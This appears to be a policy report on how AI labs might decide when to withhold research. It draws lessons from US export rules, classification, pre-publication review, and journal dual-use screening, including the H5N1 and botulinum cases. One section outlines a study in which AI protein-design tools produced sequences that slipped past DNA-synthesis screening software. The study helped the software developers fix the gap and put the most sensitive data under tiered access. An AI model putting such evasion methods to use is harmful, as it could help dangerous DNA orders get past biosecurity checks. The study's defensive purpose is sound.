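A company can use the Commerce Department's exclusion. The rules mention companies alongside researchers and institutions, and an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) explained that where a researcher works does not affect whether the exclusion applies, but an employer's restriction on publication does. A company cannot use the State Department's exclusion for its own research, because it is not an accredited institution of higher learning.

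The table applies the Commerce Department's rules to choices an AI lab might make, assuming the research would otherwise fall within those rules.

| The lab's choice | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Researchers intend to publish and are free to do so | The exclusion applies |
| The lab briefly delays a paper, solely to protect a patent | The exclusion still applies |
| The lab keeps a training method as a trade secret | The export rules apply once the lab makes that decision |
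| The lab's safety reviewers can block a paper | The exclusion is doubtful until they clear it, because this is not a permitted kind of review |
| The lab volunteers a paper for US government review | The exclusion applies when the lab releases the paper in line with the review |
| The lab posts a paper on an open website | The paper counts as published |

On this reading, the cryptographic methods that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding fall outside the exclusion for as long as the companies restrict them. But losing the exclusion matters less to a large AI company than to a university. The company may need licences for some foreign staff, but it already keeps many of its methods secret, can employ specialists to handle export rules, and does not depend on open classrooms and student theses. A lab that wants secrecy to put it at a disadvantage would therefore have to create that disadvantage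 itself, for example by promising not to use a withheld method in its products.

A more basic problem with copying the export rules is that, although they can discourage unnecessary secrecy, they are a poor guide to which research is too dangerous to publish. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule did not cover published weights. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. If the rule had been enforced, a developer could have needed a licence to send dangerous private weights to a single foreign partner, while another developer would not have needed one to post similar weights online for anyone to download.

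### What a lab can borrow

The yes-or-no test is the most useful part of the exclusion. A lab could promise that its researchers may publish unless it has decided in writing to withhold the work for a stated safety reason. It could also list the other checks it allows, such as a patent review, and set a time limit for each. An auditor could then look for unauthorized restrictions in contracts, staff policies and approval records without reading the papers. The auditor would still need another way to judge whether a decision to withhold a paper was justified.

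A lab can also make some decisions about withholding results before a project begins, as NSDD-189 requires of agencies. At that point, nobody knows whether the results will be valuable to competitors or embarrassing to the company, so commercial and reputational motives have less influence on a decision about danger. A lab could identify a project on pathogens as sensitive at the start and specify which results it might withhold. Early decisions work less well for surprises, such as a general-purpose model finding a weakness in encryption. The lab could require stronger reasons for withholding results from research it had not marked as sensitive.

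The third feature a lab should borrow is a single procedure for withholding research. This matters because, as the university surveys show, restrictions spread through contract clauses and new labels that bypassed classification. A lab should treat "internal only", "publication deferred" and "awaiting approval" as withholding if they keep finished research from the public, and put them all through the same procedure. The procedure can still allow outcomes between full publication and full secrecy. Without them, reviewers might withhold a whole paper when a small redaction would be enough.

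The US definition of fundamental research would be a bad one for an AI lab to copy. It covers work that researchers "ordinarily" publish, so a lab could shrink its promise just by publishing less. The export rules also let a company keep research secret for commercial reasons if it accepts the consequences, but a promise to publish with a safety exception has to rule those reasons out.

A lab also cannot reproduce the separation between the government and the university. An agency that wants secrecy has to either classify the work under rules the researchers did not write or persuade the university to accept a restriction. The university can refuse the money, and the 20 universities in the surveys turned down 15 awards in the first period and 16 in the second. In an AI company, the researchers, the reviewers and the executives who might profit from secrecy work for the same organization,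 and the researchers have no comparable power to refuse.

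## What does the review of classified information show about secrecy that grows?

An AI lab that reviews its own papers for danger is much like a government agency deciding which of its own documents to classify. US presidents have written rules to control classification since 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt issued the first executive order on it. Today an official who classifies information must have a specific reason, sign the decision and set an end date, which is more than AI companies have promised about their research. Yet even the office that supervises the system calls over-classification, or keeping information secret without good reason, a longstanding problem.

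### The rules on paper

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the present classification rules. National Security Council staff set out to overhaul them in June 2022 but had produced no new policy by the end of fiscal 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The office (ISOO), which is the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, was still issuing instructions under the 2009 order in August 2026 (ISOO, 2026).

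An official may classify information only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to make original classification decisions.
2. The US government owns, produced or controls the information.
3. The information falls under one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official judges that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

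Because of the second condition, a discovery that a private company makes on its own usually falls outside the order, even if it concerns encryption.

The eight subjects include weapons, intelligence methods, cryptology and the vulnerabilities of important systems. The list is closed, but one entry is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which could cover much of what an advanced AI lab does. The main limit on secrecy therefore has to be the duty to describe the damage. But officials only have to be able to describe the damage; they don't have to write the description down. The marking on the document only has to give a concise reason that cites the subject. A reviewer ten years later may find a reference to the paragraph on cryptology and nothing about who would have been hurt. A lab that borrows this rule should make its reviewers describe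 the harm in writing.

Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether it needs protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* noted that President Clinton's 1995 order had the same rule. President Bush dropped it in 2003, and President Obama restored it. The rule is sensible but weak, because nobody can enforce it in court and it doesn't restrain an official who has no doubt.

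Officials may never classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay releasing information that doesn't need protection for national security. The same prohibitions apply to keeping information classified, so an official can't prolong secrecy for a forbidden reason, even if it was justified at first. A lab could usefully copy this rule, because a result that was dangerous last year may now be merely valuable to competitors. However, the prohibitions depend on an official's motives, which are hard to prove. An official who can point to a real danger may lawfully classify a document that also happens to embarrass the agency.

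A single sentence in the order forbids classifying basic research unless it is clearly related to national security. NSDD-189 relies on the same classification system to control fundamental research.

Every original decision to classify information must set a date or event that ends the classification. The standard limit is 10 years, but an official can choose up to 25 if the information will stay sensitive that long. Records of lasting historical value lose their classification after 25 years even if nobody has reviewed them, unless an agency head claims one of nine exemptions. Under the order, "no information may remain classified indefinitely", and there are further limits at 50 and 75 years. However, the identities of informants and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction are exempt from the 50-year limit, and agencies can seek approval to go past 75. LLRX's *Unlocking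 History* (2024), an article in an online legal journal, argued that there is no enforceable 75-year rule in practice because staff still review old records line by line before releasing them.

### How one decision turns into thousands

An original decision is the first judgement that a piece of information needs protection. In fiscal 2024, agencies reported only 1,661 delegations of the authority to make one. Most other people with a security clearance can make *derivative* decisions, marking a new document as classified because it repeats or summarizes something already classified.

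Suppose an official decides that the range of a new radar is secret. The agency records this decision in a classification guide, which lists what its staff must protect, at what level and for how long. An engineer who mentions the range in a report then marks the report secret, and an analyst who repeats the range in a summary of the report marks the summary secret too. The order requires both to respect the original decision, and neither has to consider whether revealing the range would still do any damage.

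Copying can also lengthen secrecy. A document that draws on several classified sources takes the latest of their end dates. If the analyst summarizes one source that is secret until 2030 and another that is secret until 2045, the summary stays classified until 2045, and anyone who draws on it will normally carry that date forward. The order partly offsets this by requiring writers to mark which portions are classified and, where practicable, to put a small amount of secret material in a separate addendum.

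The last government-wide counts are from fiscal 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' figures were so poor and inconsistent. It found the same problem in a fiscal 2024 inspection, when an agency reported creating hundreds of classified documents that turned out to be mostly email replies and forwards. Nobody can therefore say reliably whether official secrecy has grown by this measure since 2017, or how fast.

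### Who can undo a bad decision

People with access to a secret are best placed to notice that it is unnecessary. Under the order, they are "encouraged and expected" to challenge a classification they believe is wrong. Their agency must offer an impartial review and protect them from retribution, and they can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. In fiscal 2024 the panel received one such appeal, from someone at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were secret. Other challenges may have succeeded inside agencies without reaching the panel, but one appeal in a year suggests that a right to object is not enough when an employee has little to gain from using it.

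The next check is a periodic review of the classification guides, which can correct thousands of copied decisions at once. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) said agencies were using more than 2,000 guides when Obama signed the order, and thought a faithful review could rewrite the "software" of government secrecy. In fiscal 2024, ISOO still found eight of the nine guides it examined deficient. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader, and one did not properly specify when secrecy should end. Another agency's guide met the rules, but none of the employees ISOO interviewed used it or knew it existed.

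People outside the government can ask an agency to review a particular document for declassification. They have to describe it well enough for staff to find it, which is difficult if they don't know what exists. The agency can refuse if it reviewed the document in the past two years, and some intelligence files and White House records are exempt. An agency can also decline to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is classified, which officials call a "Glomar" response.

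Someone whose request fails can appeal within the agency and then to the panel. The panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council. The CIA can add a voting member when its own information is at issue. Most of these bodies produce secrets themselves, but the panel decides by majority, so no single agency can block a document's release. Intelligence agencies had a veto from 2003 until the 2009 order removed it, as FAS noted.

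The panel has often overruled agencies. The table combines the panel's fiscal 2024 results with earlier totals from FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* and from Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive. The Archive is a private research group that campaigns for the release of records.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | More released, in full or part | Secrecy fully upheld |
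|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to about 2011 | 1,195 | 24% | 64% | 36% |
| 1996 to fiscal 2015 | Over 2,400 | About 29% | About 75% | About 25% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 61% | 79% | 21% |

These figures are good evidence that agencies keep secrets for too long when they review their own decisions. An agency had defended the secrecy of many of these documents, sometimes twice, before officials from other departments looked at the same pages and released more of them. But the figures do not show that agencies wrongly classify three-quarters of their secrets. People appeal over documents they have reason to think are harmless, and most of the cases concern old records whose original classification may have been right. The fiscal 2024 percentages also rest on only 14 appeals.

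The panel's great weakness is that it is slow. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 that were invalid or withdrawn, while 34 new ones arrived. About 1,200 were waiting. At those rates, clearing the backlog would take roughly 50 years. LLRX found that the panel doesn't take cases in order of arrival, so people have little idea when it will reach theirs.

Agencies caused much of this delay. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that more than half of the waiting appeals exist because an agency missed a deadline for answering. Under ISOO's August 2026 instructions, the panel can send these cases back, and an agency that has failed to answer a request within a year then gets another year. The instructions don't require the document's release if the agency misses the second deadline too. The 2009 order has a stronger rule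 for old records that the National Declassification Center refers to an agency. If the agency doesn't decide within a year whether a record still contains its secrets, its information in that record is automatically declassified. A lab could use the same default for its own reviews and publish the research if a reviewer doesn't decide by the deadline.

The August instructions are more promising on precedent, because agencies must now change their guides to match each of the panel's rulings. ISOO promised that the panel's staff will ask agencies to confirm that they have done so. The order had only told agencies to consider the rulings in some of their decisions, and LLRX complained in 2024 that agencies weren't learning from them and that the panel gave no real public reasons. If agencies comply with the new instructions, one successful appeal could correct many copies, but it is too early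 to tell whether they will.

ISOO also inspects agencies. In fiscal 2024 it visited five, sampled 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common fault was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. Other documents had the wrong duration or named the wrong authority. ISOO did not publish a separate rate for over-classification, and the 34% doesn't measure it. These errors prevent later reviewers from tracing a document to the original decision to classify it. Without the list of sources, they can't tell why the document is secret or when the reason will expire. ISOO's director can order an agency to declassify information that it classified in breach of the order, though the agency may appeal to the president.

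### Why good rules did not keep secrecy small

Like a lab's reviewers, officials have more to fear from releasing too much than too little. The order allows sanctions for improper classification as well as for leaks, but agencies rarely punish over-classification. The Knight First Amendment Institute proposed fining the senior leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify and paying employees whose good-faith challenges succeed. The payments seem the better idea for a lab, because reviewers who face penalties for both kinds of mistake will probably still worry more about causing a catastrophe, while researchers with a reason to object can press them to publish.

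Copying makes the imbalance worse because it extends secrecy without involving the person who first judged it necessary. The rules for original decisions are demanding, but fewer than 60,000 decisions fell under them in 2017. Nearly all of that year's classification happened under the much lighter rules for copying. An AI lab could easily repeat this mistake if its safety team decides that one technique is dangerous and staff then withhold every later paper that mentions it. The original decision might get careful scrutiny and the later ones almost none. Each withheld paper therefore needs its own check that the danger still exists and that the paper would add to it.

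Agencies also have few people checking classification compared with the number creating it. They reported the equivalent of 649 full-time staff for inspecting their own classification programmes in fiscal 2024, and 23 for declassification connected with the appeals panel. Software can help with old records. By June 2024 the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables, more than its staff could have handled unaided. But software that suggests classification markings also makes it easier to create secrets, and even if records are reviewed faster, someone must have the authority to release them.

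The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created to advise the government on secrecy, spent nearly two decades asking for the release of important records about the September 11 attacks. The public did not receive them until the 25th anniversary of the attacks, according to the board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026).

Agencies can also avoid the rules on classification by using other labels, as some did with university research after 2001. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed legislation that would let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information" requested under public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. If Congress passed it, the Pentagon could keep some records from the public without meeting the order's conditions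 for classifying them.

### The officials' case for caution

Officials have good reasons to be careful. Nobody can undo a release, and a harmless-looking detail may expose an informant when combined with details from elsewhere. The official who wrote the document often doesn't know what an adversary already has. For this reason, the order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new and damaging.

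The appeals panel sometimes agrees to keep even very old records secret. In 2026 it kept three documents entirely secret, including a 1963 telegram, to protect human intelligence, and upheld two refusals by the CIA to confirm or deny that records existed, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*. In the introduction to its fiscal 2025 report, ISOO called secrecy "a necessary attribute of sovereignty". An informant's family may still be at risk after 60 years, so releasing every record at a fixed age would sometimes do serious harm.

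These arguments for caution are weaker for the tenth document that repeats a secret, or for refusing to reconsider a secret after 30 years, because by then officials have had time to find out whether the danger is real. A lab can respect the arguments by making a short hold fairly easy to impose and much harder to extend.

### Secret from birth: *The Progressive* in 1979

The secrecy rules for nuclear weapons come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, not an executive order. Under the Act, information about how to design, make or use such weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret". Nobody has to decide that a particular fact is dangerous, describe the damage its release could cause or set a date for the secrecy to end.

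The government tested this power against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. In early 1979 the magazine was preparing an article by freelance journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and said he had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that the article contained secret concepts even if some of its parts were public.

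In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the technical material. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes great industrial resources, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage free speech, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. Given that framing, it is hard to see how any judge could have allowed publication.

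The ban lasted about six months. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the government can suppress information that a private citizen has worked out independently.

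The government had no lasting way to protect an idea that amateurs could reconstruct, and its lawsuit drew far more attention to the article than a small magazine could have. The case doesn't prove that the article was harmless, and a delay can be valuable when no defence exists against a weapon. But the born-secret rule left the judge to assess the danger under great pressure, because the law had not required anyone to assess it earlier. A lab would create the same problem if it declared a whole subject secret in advance, such as everything its models discover about encryption. It can flag the subject for review, but someone still has to assess what harm each result would do.

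### Former officials and *Edgar v. Haines*

Many former intelligence and military employees must submit books, articles and even some speeches to their old agencies for pre-publication review, often for life. The Supreme Court upheld this duty in 1980 in the case of Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without approval. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but the court still made Snepp hand over his earnings from it because he had broken his agreement to submit it for review.

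In 2019, five former officials challenged the review systems of the CIA, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute represented them. The former officials argued that the rules were vague, covered more than classified information and set no firm deadlines. One of them, Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months for clearance to publish a book about the abuse of prisoners after September 11.

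A federal appeals court ruled against the officials in 2021 in *Edgar v. Haines*. It found the systems reasonable because the officials had agreed to them in return for access to secrets, which the government has a strong interest in protecting. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. The ruling settled whether the systems were constitutional under the precedent set by Snepp's case, but it provides little information about how well they work.

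Former officials also have fewer ways to contest a reviewer's decision. The 2009 order excludes manuscripts submitted for pre-publication review from both its internal challenges and its requests for declassification review. An author can appeal within the agency or go to court, but a publisher may lose interest long before a judge rules. An agency can therefore limit what gets published through delay, without ever formally refusing permission. Reviewers at an AI lab could similarly delay a researcher who wants to present a result while it is still new, so a deadline needs to apply to the review as well as to any later hold.

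### Making an agency list what it withholds

US courts have partly solved the problem that outsiders can't contest the withholding of a document they haven't read. In the early 1970s, Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The commission refused, saying only in general terms that the documents were exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. Vaughn could not show that this was wrong, because only the commission knew what was in the documents.

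In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court held that this wrongly put the burden on the requester. It required the government to divide the documents into parts, list the parts it was withholding, and give a specific exemption and reason for each. Lawyers call the result a *Vaughn index*. A useful entry might give a memo's date, author and general subject, along with the reason for withholding its second paragraph, such as that it would identify a confidential source. The requester can then point out that the source has since spoken publicly, or that the reason covers one paragraph while the agency has withheld ten pages. The judge can also read disputed documents in private, a power that Congress confirmed for classified records in 1974.

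The index commits an agency to reasons that someone can later test against the document. It works less well in national security cases, because judges give considerable weight to officials' predictions of harm and accept fairly general descriptions. An agency that gives a Glomar response doesn't have to list the records, though it must justify refusing to say whether they exist. Preparing an index takes a lot of work, and an agency normally does it only after someone has sued.

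A lab could draw up such a list as it makes each decision, while its reviewers still remember their reasons. To write even a short entry, they would have to separate the dangerous part of a paper from the rest. But Vaughn got his answer because the law let him sue and a judge could order the commission to explain itself. Readers of a lab's research have no comparable right, so the lab would have to give an outsider the power to demand the list and question its entries.

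## How do journals screen papers for misuse, and what became of the details they held back?

When a scientific journal checks a paper for misuse, the person who decides neither did the research nor employs the researchers. An editor can refuse a paper that would help someone cause serious harm. But unlike a government agency or an AI company, the journal doesn't control the work. Researchers can take a refused paper to another journal or post it online, so a refusal doesn't make the result secret.

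### From a flag to a decision

After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and news organizations in 2001, some scientists and politicians began to ask whether research journals might be helping terrorists. A group of editors met in Washington in January 2003 to discuss this. In the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), editors from *Nature*, *Science* and other leading journals agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish, although they couldn't define it in advance. They said that if an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, the authors should change the paper or the journal should not publish it.

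The editors also promised to publish papers in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Redaction makes that promise hard to keep, because the passage most useful to an attacker is often the one another laboratory needs to repeat the work. The group left each journal to decide how to resolve this conflict.

In 2005, the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise it on biological research that others could misuse. The board defined "dual-use research of concern" as work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Journals can ignore its advice. Also in 2005, the board supported publishing a paper on the reconstructed 1918 pandemic flu virus, but asked the authors to say more about the benefits of their research. *Science* published the paper without the changes, according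 to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor, wrote that officials could advise a journal but could not order it to withhold unclassified work. He cited NSDD-189, the Reagan directive on fundamental research.

The journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) have one of the best-documented procedures. Casadevall, Dermody and colleagues (2015), in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, traced its questionnaire for reviewers to 2007. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, described how it worked across 16 journals:

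1. Software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and the names of pathogens and toxins on a government list.
2. People also check the manuscript against a set of questions about possible misuse.
3. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief examines the paper and may consult a committee that includes current and former NSABB members.
4. The editor decides whether to publish the paper, ask for changes or refuse it. ASM has published some flagged papers with an editorial alongside.

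Other journals rely more on authors. Around 2011, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asked authors to flag their own research if it was potentially dangerous, according to a report in *Science Editor*. The journals could then consult security experts. This approach takes little work, but it succeeds only if authors recognize the danger and are willing to mention it.

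### How often journals refuse a paper

The National Academies found that nobody collects figures on refusals across journals, so the evidence comes from individual publishers and surveys. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life-science journals, of which 155 replied. Harris (2016), an arms-control researcher at the University of Maryland, told a National Academies committee about a separate survey of 127 chief editors.

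| Who reported | Papers that raised a concern | Refused over misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nine ASM journals, annual figures given in 2017 | 0.04% of submissions mentioned a pathogen or toxin of concern | None solely for this reason |
| *Nature*, 2015–16 | Six papers needed a technical assessment | None |
| 155 journals in the first survey | 5.8% of the journals had reviewed such a paper in five years | Not reported |
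| 127 chief editors in the second survey | 11 editors had experience of a biosecurity review | None |
| NSABB, 2005–12 | The government sent it six papers | None; journals published all six |

Journals have refused papers, though. In a letter responding to the ASM editorial, Nightingale (2015) recalled an editor telling an international meeting in 2008 that her journal had refused two. It refused one, on tests for smallpox, after the author would not make the changes she wanted, and another journal then published it. The other modelled anthrax attacks. Harris knew of no other refusals between the board's creation and 2016.

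Editors have published even the most disputed papers. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) lists work on the 1918 flu virus, two kinds of bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. In each case, the editors or their advisers eventually favoured publication.

### What a very low refusal rate can show

These figures are good evidence that the journals have rarely used their exception. A microbiologist who submits a paper to one of them has almost no chance of having it rejected after a misuse review.

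These figures are much weaker evidence that dangerous papers are rare, because the count would also be low if editors seldom recognized them. Only 7.7% of the 155 journals had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without ever hearing the term "dual use". Harris reported that nine in ten journals without a policy had no plans to write one, although nearly three-quarters of the editors surveyed accepted some responsibility for considering biosecurity. Michael Imperiale, a virologist and former NSABB member, told the National Academies that neither reviewers nor editors had the right training to identify dangerous research.

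Some of the samples are also very small. If each of *Nature*'s six papers had faced a one-in-three chance of refusal, all six would still have passed about 9% of the time. And a count of refusals misses papers that authors toned down before submitting, or never wrote.

Harris pointed out that researchers, their institutions' reviewers and journal editors all have an interest in publication. Scientists build careers on papers, and editors tend to see restrictions as an attack on a basic principle of science. Reviewers at an AI company may have the opposite bias. The journals' record therefore shows that an exception can stay narrow when the people applying it would rather not use it, but it gives little reason to expect the same at a company that gains from withholding.

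Better records would help to distinguish between these explanations, but few organizations keep them. *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023) identified 380 life sciences organizations and found some evidence that 52 of them had a practice for managing biological risks. Those with established practices rarely documented them formally, and many were reluctant to discuss them in public. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) similarly found little public explanation of how reviewers assessed research. If a journal published the number of papers it flagged, the changes it requested and its reasons, outsiders could judge its screening much better than they can from a refusal rate of zero.

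### The H5N1 papers

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two teams with US government funding set out to learn whether that could change, and each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, based at the University of Wisconsin, submitted its paper to *Nature*.

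NSABB received both manuscripts in November 2011. It recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the mutation data and experimental details that would let others repeat the work. It also wanted the authors to explain their goals, the possible benefits to public health and their safety precautions. More than 20 board members explained the recommendation in a joint comment, reported by The Scientist, saying they thought full publication could do significant harm and that this harm outweighed the benefits.

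Laboratories that track bird flu had good reason to want the mutation data, since it might help them recognize a dangerous strain, but no system existed for giving it only to them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) argued that US policy offered only open publication or classification, and that classifying the papers was impractical because the researchers had worked in an unclassified setting. Redaction could also have ended the research's exclusion from export controls, so the researchers might have needed a licence to send the missing details to a foreign health laboratory.

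According to Harris, both NSABB and the World Health Organization (WHO) also worried that withholding the results would endanger a 2011 international agreement to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. Countries had reached that agreement after years of argument, and those that supplied samples could reasonably object if a few governments decided who could see what scientists had learned from them. In February 2012, experts at a WHO meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

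In March the board considered revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further changes. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and had heard new evidence that the mutation data could improve surveillance. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it.

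It is hard to know how much each reason mattered. Both the manuscripts and the board's understanding of what redaction would involve had changed. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda to favour publication. If a trusted organization had been ready to hold the details, the board might well have stood by its original advice on Fouchier's paper. The board urged the government to develop a system for controlled access quickly.

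The Dutch government meanwhile treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export. It refused to let him send the revised paper to *Science* without a licence, which he applied for under protest and received in April 2012. Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the requirement in court, arguing that European rules exempted basic scientific research. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence. Researchers still didn't know when the government might again use export law to hold up a paper that a journal wanted to publish.

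The journals published modified versions of both papers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2012) noted. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the details stayed out of print for about seven months after the board first saw them. The delay gave officials time to issue a new policy requiring agencies to review the research they funded for similar risks, but it didn't produce a system for sharing sensitive details.

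In 2012, *Nature*'s editors adopted a general policy against redacting key findings or giving them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, the journal's editor, later told the National Academies that redaction prevents proper peer review and further research. He also asked who would hold the data, what criteria would determine access, who would apply them, and how a university could keep the information confidential after receiving it.

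### The botulinum toxin called "type H"

Botulinum toxins cause botulism, a paralysing illness that doctors treat with antitoxins. Scientists knew of seven types of the toxin, labelled A to G, until 2013, when researchers at the California Department of Public Health found what seemed to be an eighth in a baby with botulism. The available antitoxins did not neutralize it in their tests.

The researchers withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because there was no known antidote. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the discovery without the sequence, along with a commentary explaining the decision. This withheld much less than NSABB had proposed for the flu papers. The journal told readers that the toxin existed and why it might be dangerous, but omitted the data most useful to someone trying to make it. The reason for withholding the sequence also implied that it could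 be released once there was an antitoxin that worked.

The details were held back because of a claim that no treatment worked against the toxin, but later tests found that existing antitoxins could neutralize it. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review of the research, explained that the toxin is a hybrid whose parts closely resemble types A and F. Antitoxins neutralize it much less efficiently than they neutralize the standard toxins, which may help to explain the original result. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019) also reported that antitoxin against type A neutralized it, but antitoxin against type F did not. The toxin was still dangerous, as every botulinum toxin is.

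The sequence was also some of the best evidence against the claim that the toxin resisted treatment. Anyone who compared it with the known toxins could have seen the resemblance to type A and suggested testing the type A antitoxin more thoroughly. US researchers published a draft genome of the strain at the end of 2014, and news of the successful antitoxin tests followed in June 2015. Withholding the sequence briefly was still a sensible response to what the California team believed in 2013. But the team could have given the sequence and the strain to several independent laboratories at once and asked them to check whether the toxin resisted treatment.

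### AI-designed proteins and tiered access

In October 2025, *Science* published a paper with a more developed way of doing this. The paper was about screening orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and many of these companies use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. If an order matches, the company checks it more closely before shipping anything.

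Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with colleagues elsewhere, tested whether AI tools for designing proteins could be used to evade this software. Such tools can propose a version of a known protein with a different sequence but a similar predicted shape. The team gave its designs to four developers of screening software and found that the software missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the developers made changes, each updated program missed only a few percent, according to *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The researchers predicted with software whether the proteins would work but did not make them, so the study doesn't establish how many of the missed designs would have been harmful.

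The team helped the developers fix the weakness before publishing, an approach Microsoft described as a cybersecurity-style response. Publishing the general finding was then fairly safe, and it warned other screening companies that they might have the same problem.

The sequences were a harder case. Other scientists would need them to check the results or test new software, but they could also help someone get a dangerous order past a company that hadn't updated its screening. *Science* therefore agreed to tiered access, in which the paper is public but its most sensitive data and code are available only to approved applicants. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds the restricted material. The system works in four steps:

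1. The researchers divide the material into tiers according to how much harm it could do.
2. An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they need the material.
3. Experts in biosecurity review the request.
4. A successful applicant signs an agreement limiting how they may use and share what they receive.

Microsoft gave IBBIS money to maintain the archive, and material can move to a less restricted tier if the danger declines. Researchers at universities, companies and public laboratories can apply, but people without an institution will probably find it harder to show a legitimate purpose.

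This largely answers Campbell's questions, since IBBIS holds the data, applicants know what they have to show, and experts decide. His worry about confidentiality is the hardest to address, because IBBIS can't take back a file once an approved user has leaked it. The reviewers can reduce the risk by approving few people and giving each only what they need, but then fewer scientists can check the work.

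IBBIS is more independent than Microsoft's own staff would be, since it has no AI products to protect. But it isn't fully independent, because Tessa Alexanian, who worked there, co-wrote the paper, as the citation on *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the work, shows. For a single paper this seems a minor conflict of interest, and her knowledge of the material was probably useful. If a company sent many papers to the same organization and paid for their storage, outsiders would have more reason to ask whether the organization could refuse a restriction it thought unnecessary.

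Tiered access, like redaction, works better for data such as these sequences than for an idea that fits in one sentence. The protection also lasts only until someone else produces similar sequences with similar tools, so the updates to the screening software probably matter more than the restrictions on the data.

### US policy since the May 2025 order

The US government now tries to stop the most dangerous biological research before it begins, and asks little of journals. On May 5, 2025, President Trump gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace a policy on dual-use research that was due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told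 Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The government released the replacement on July 28, 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

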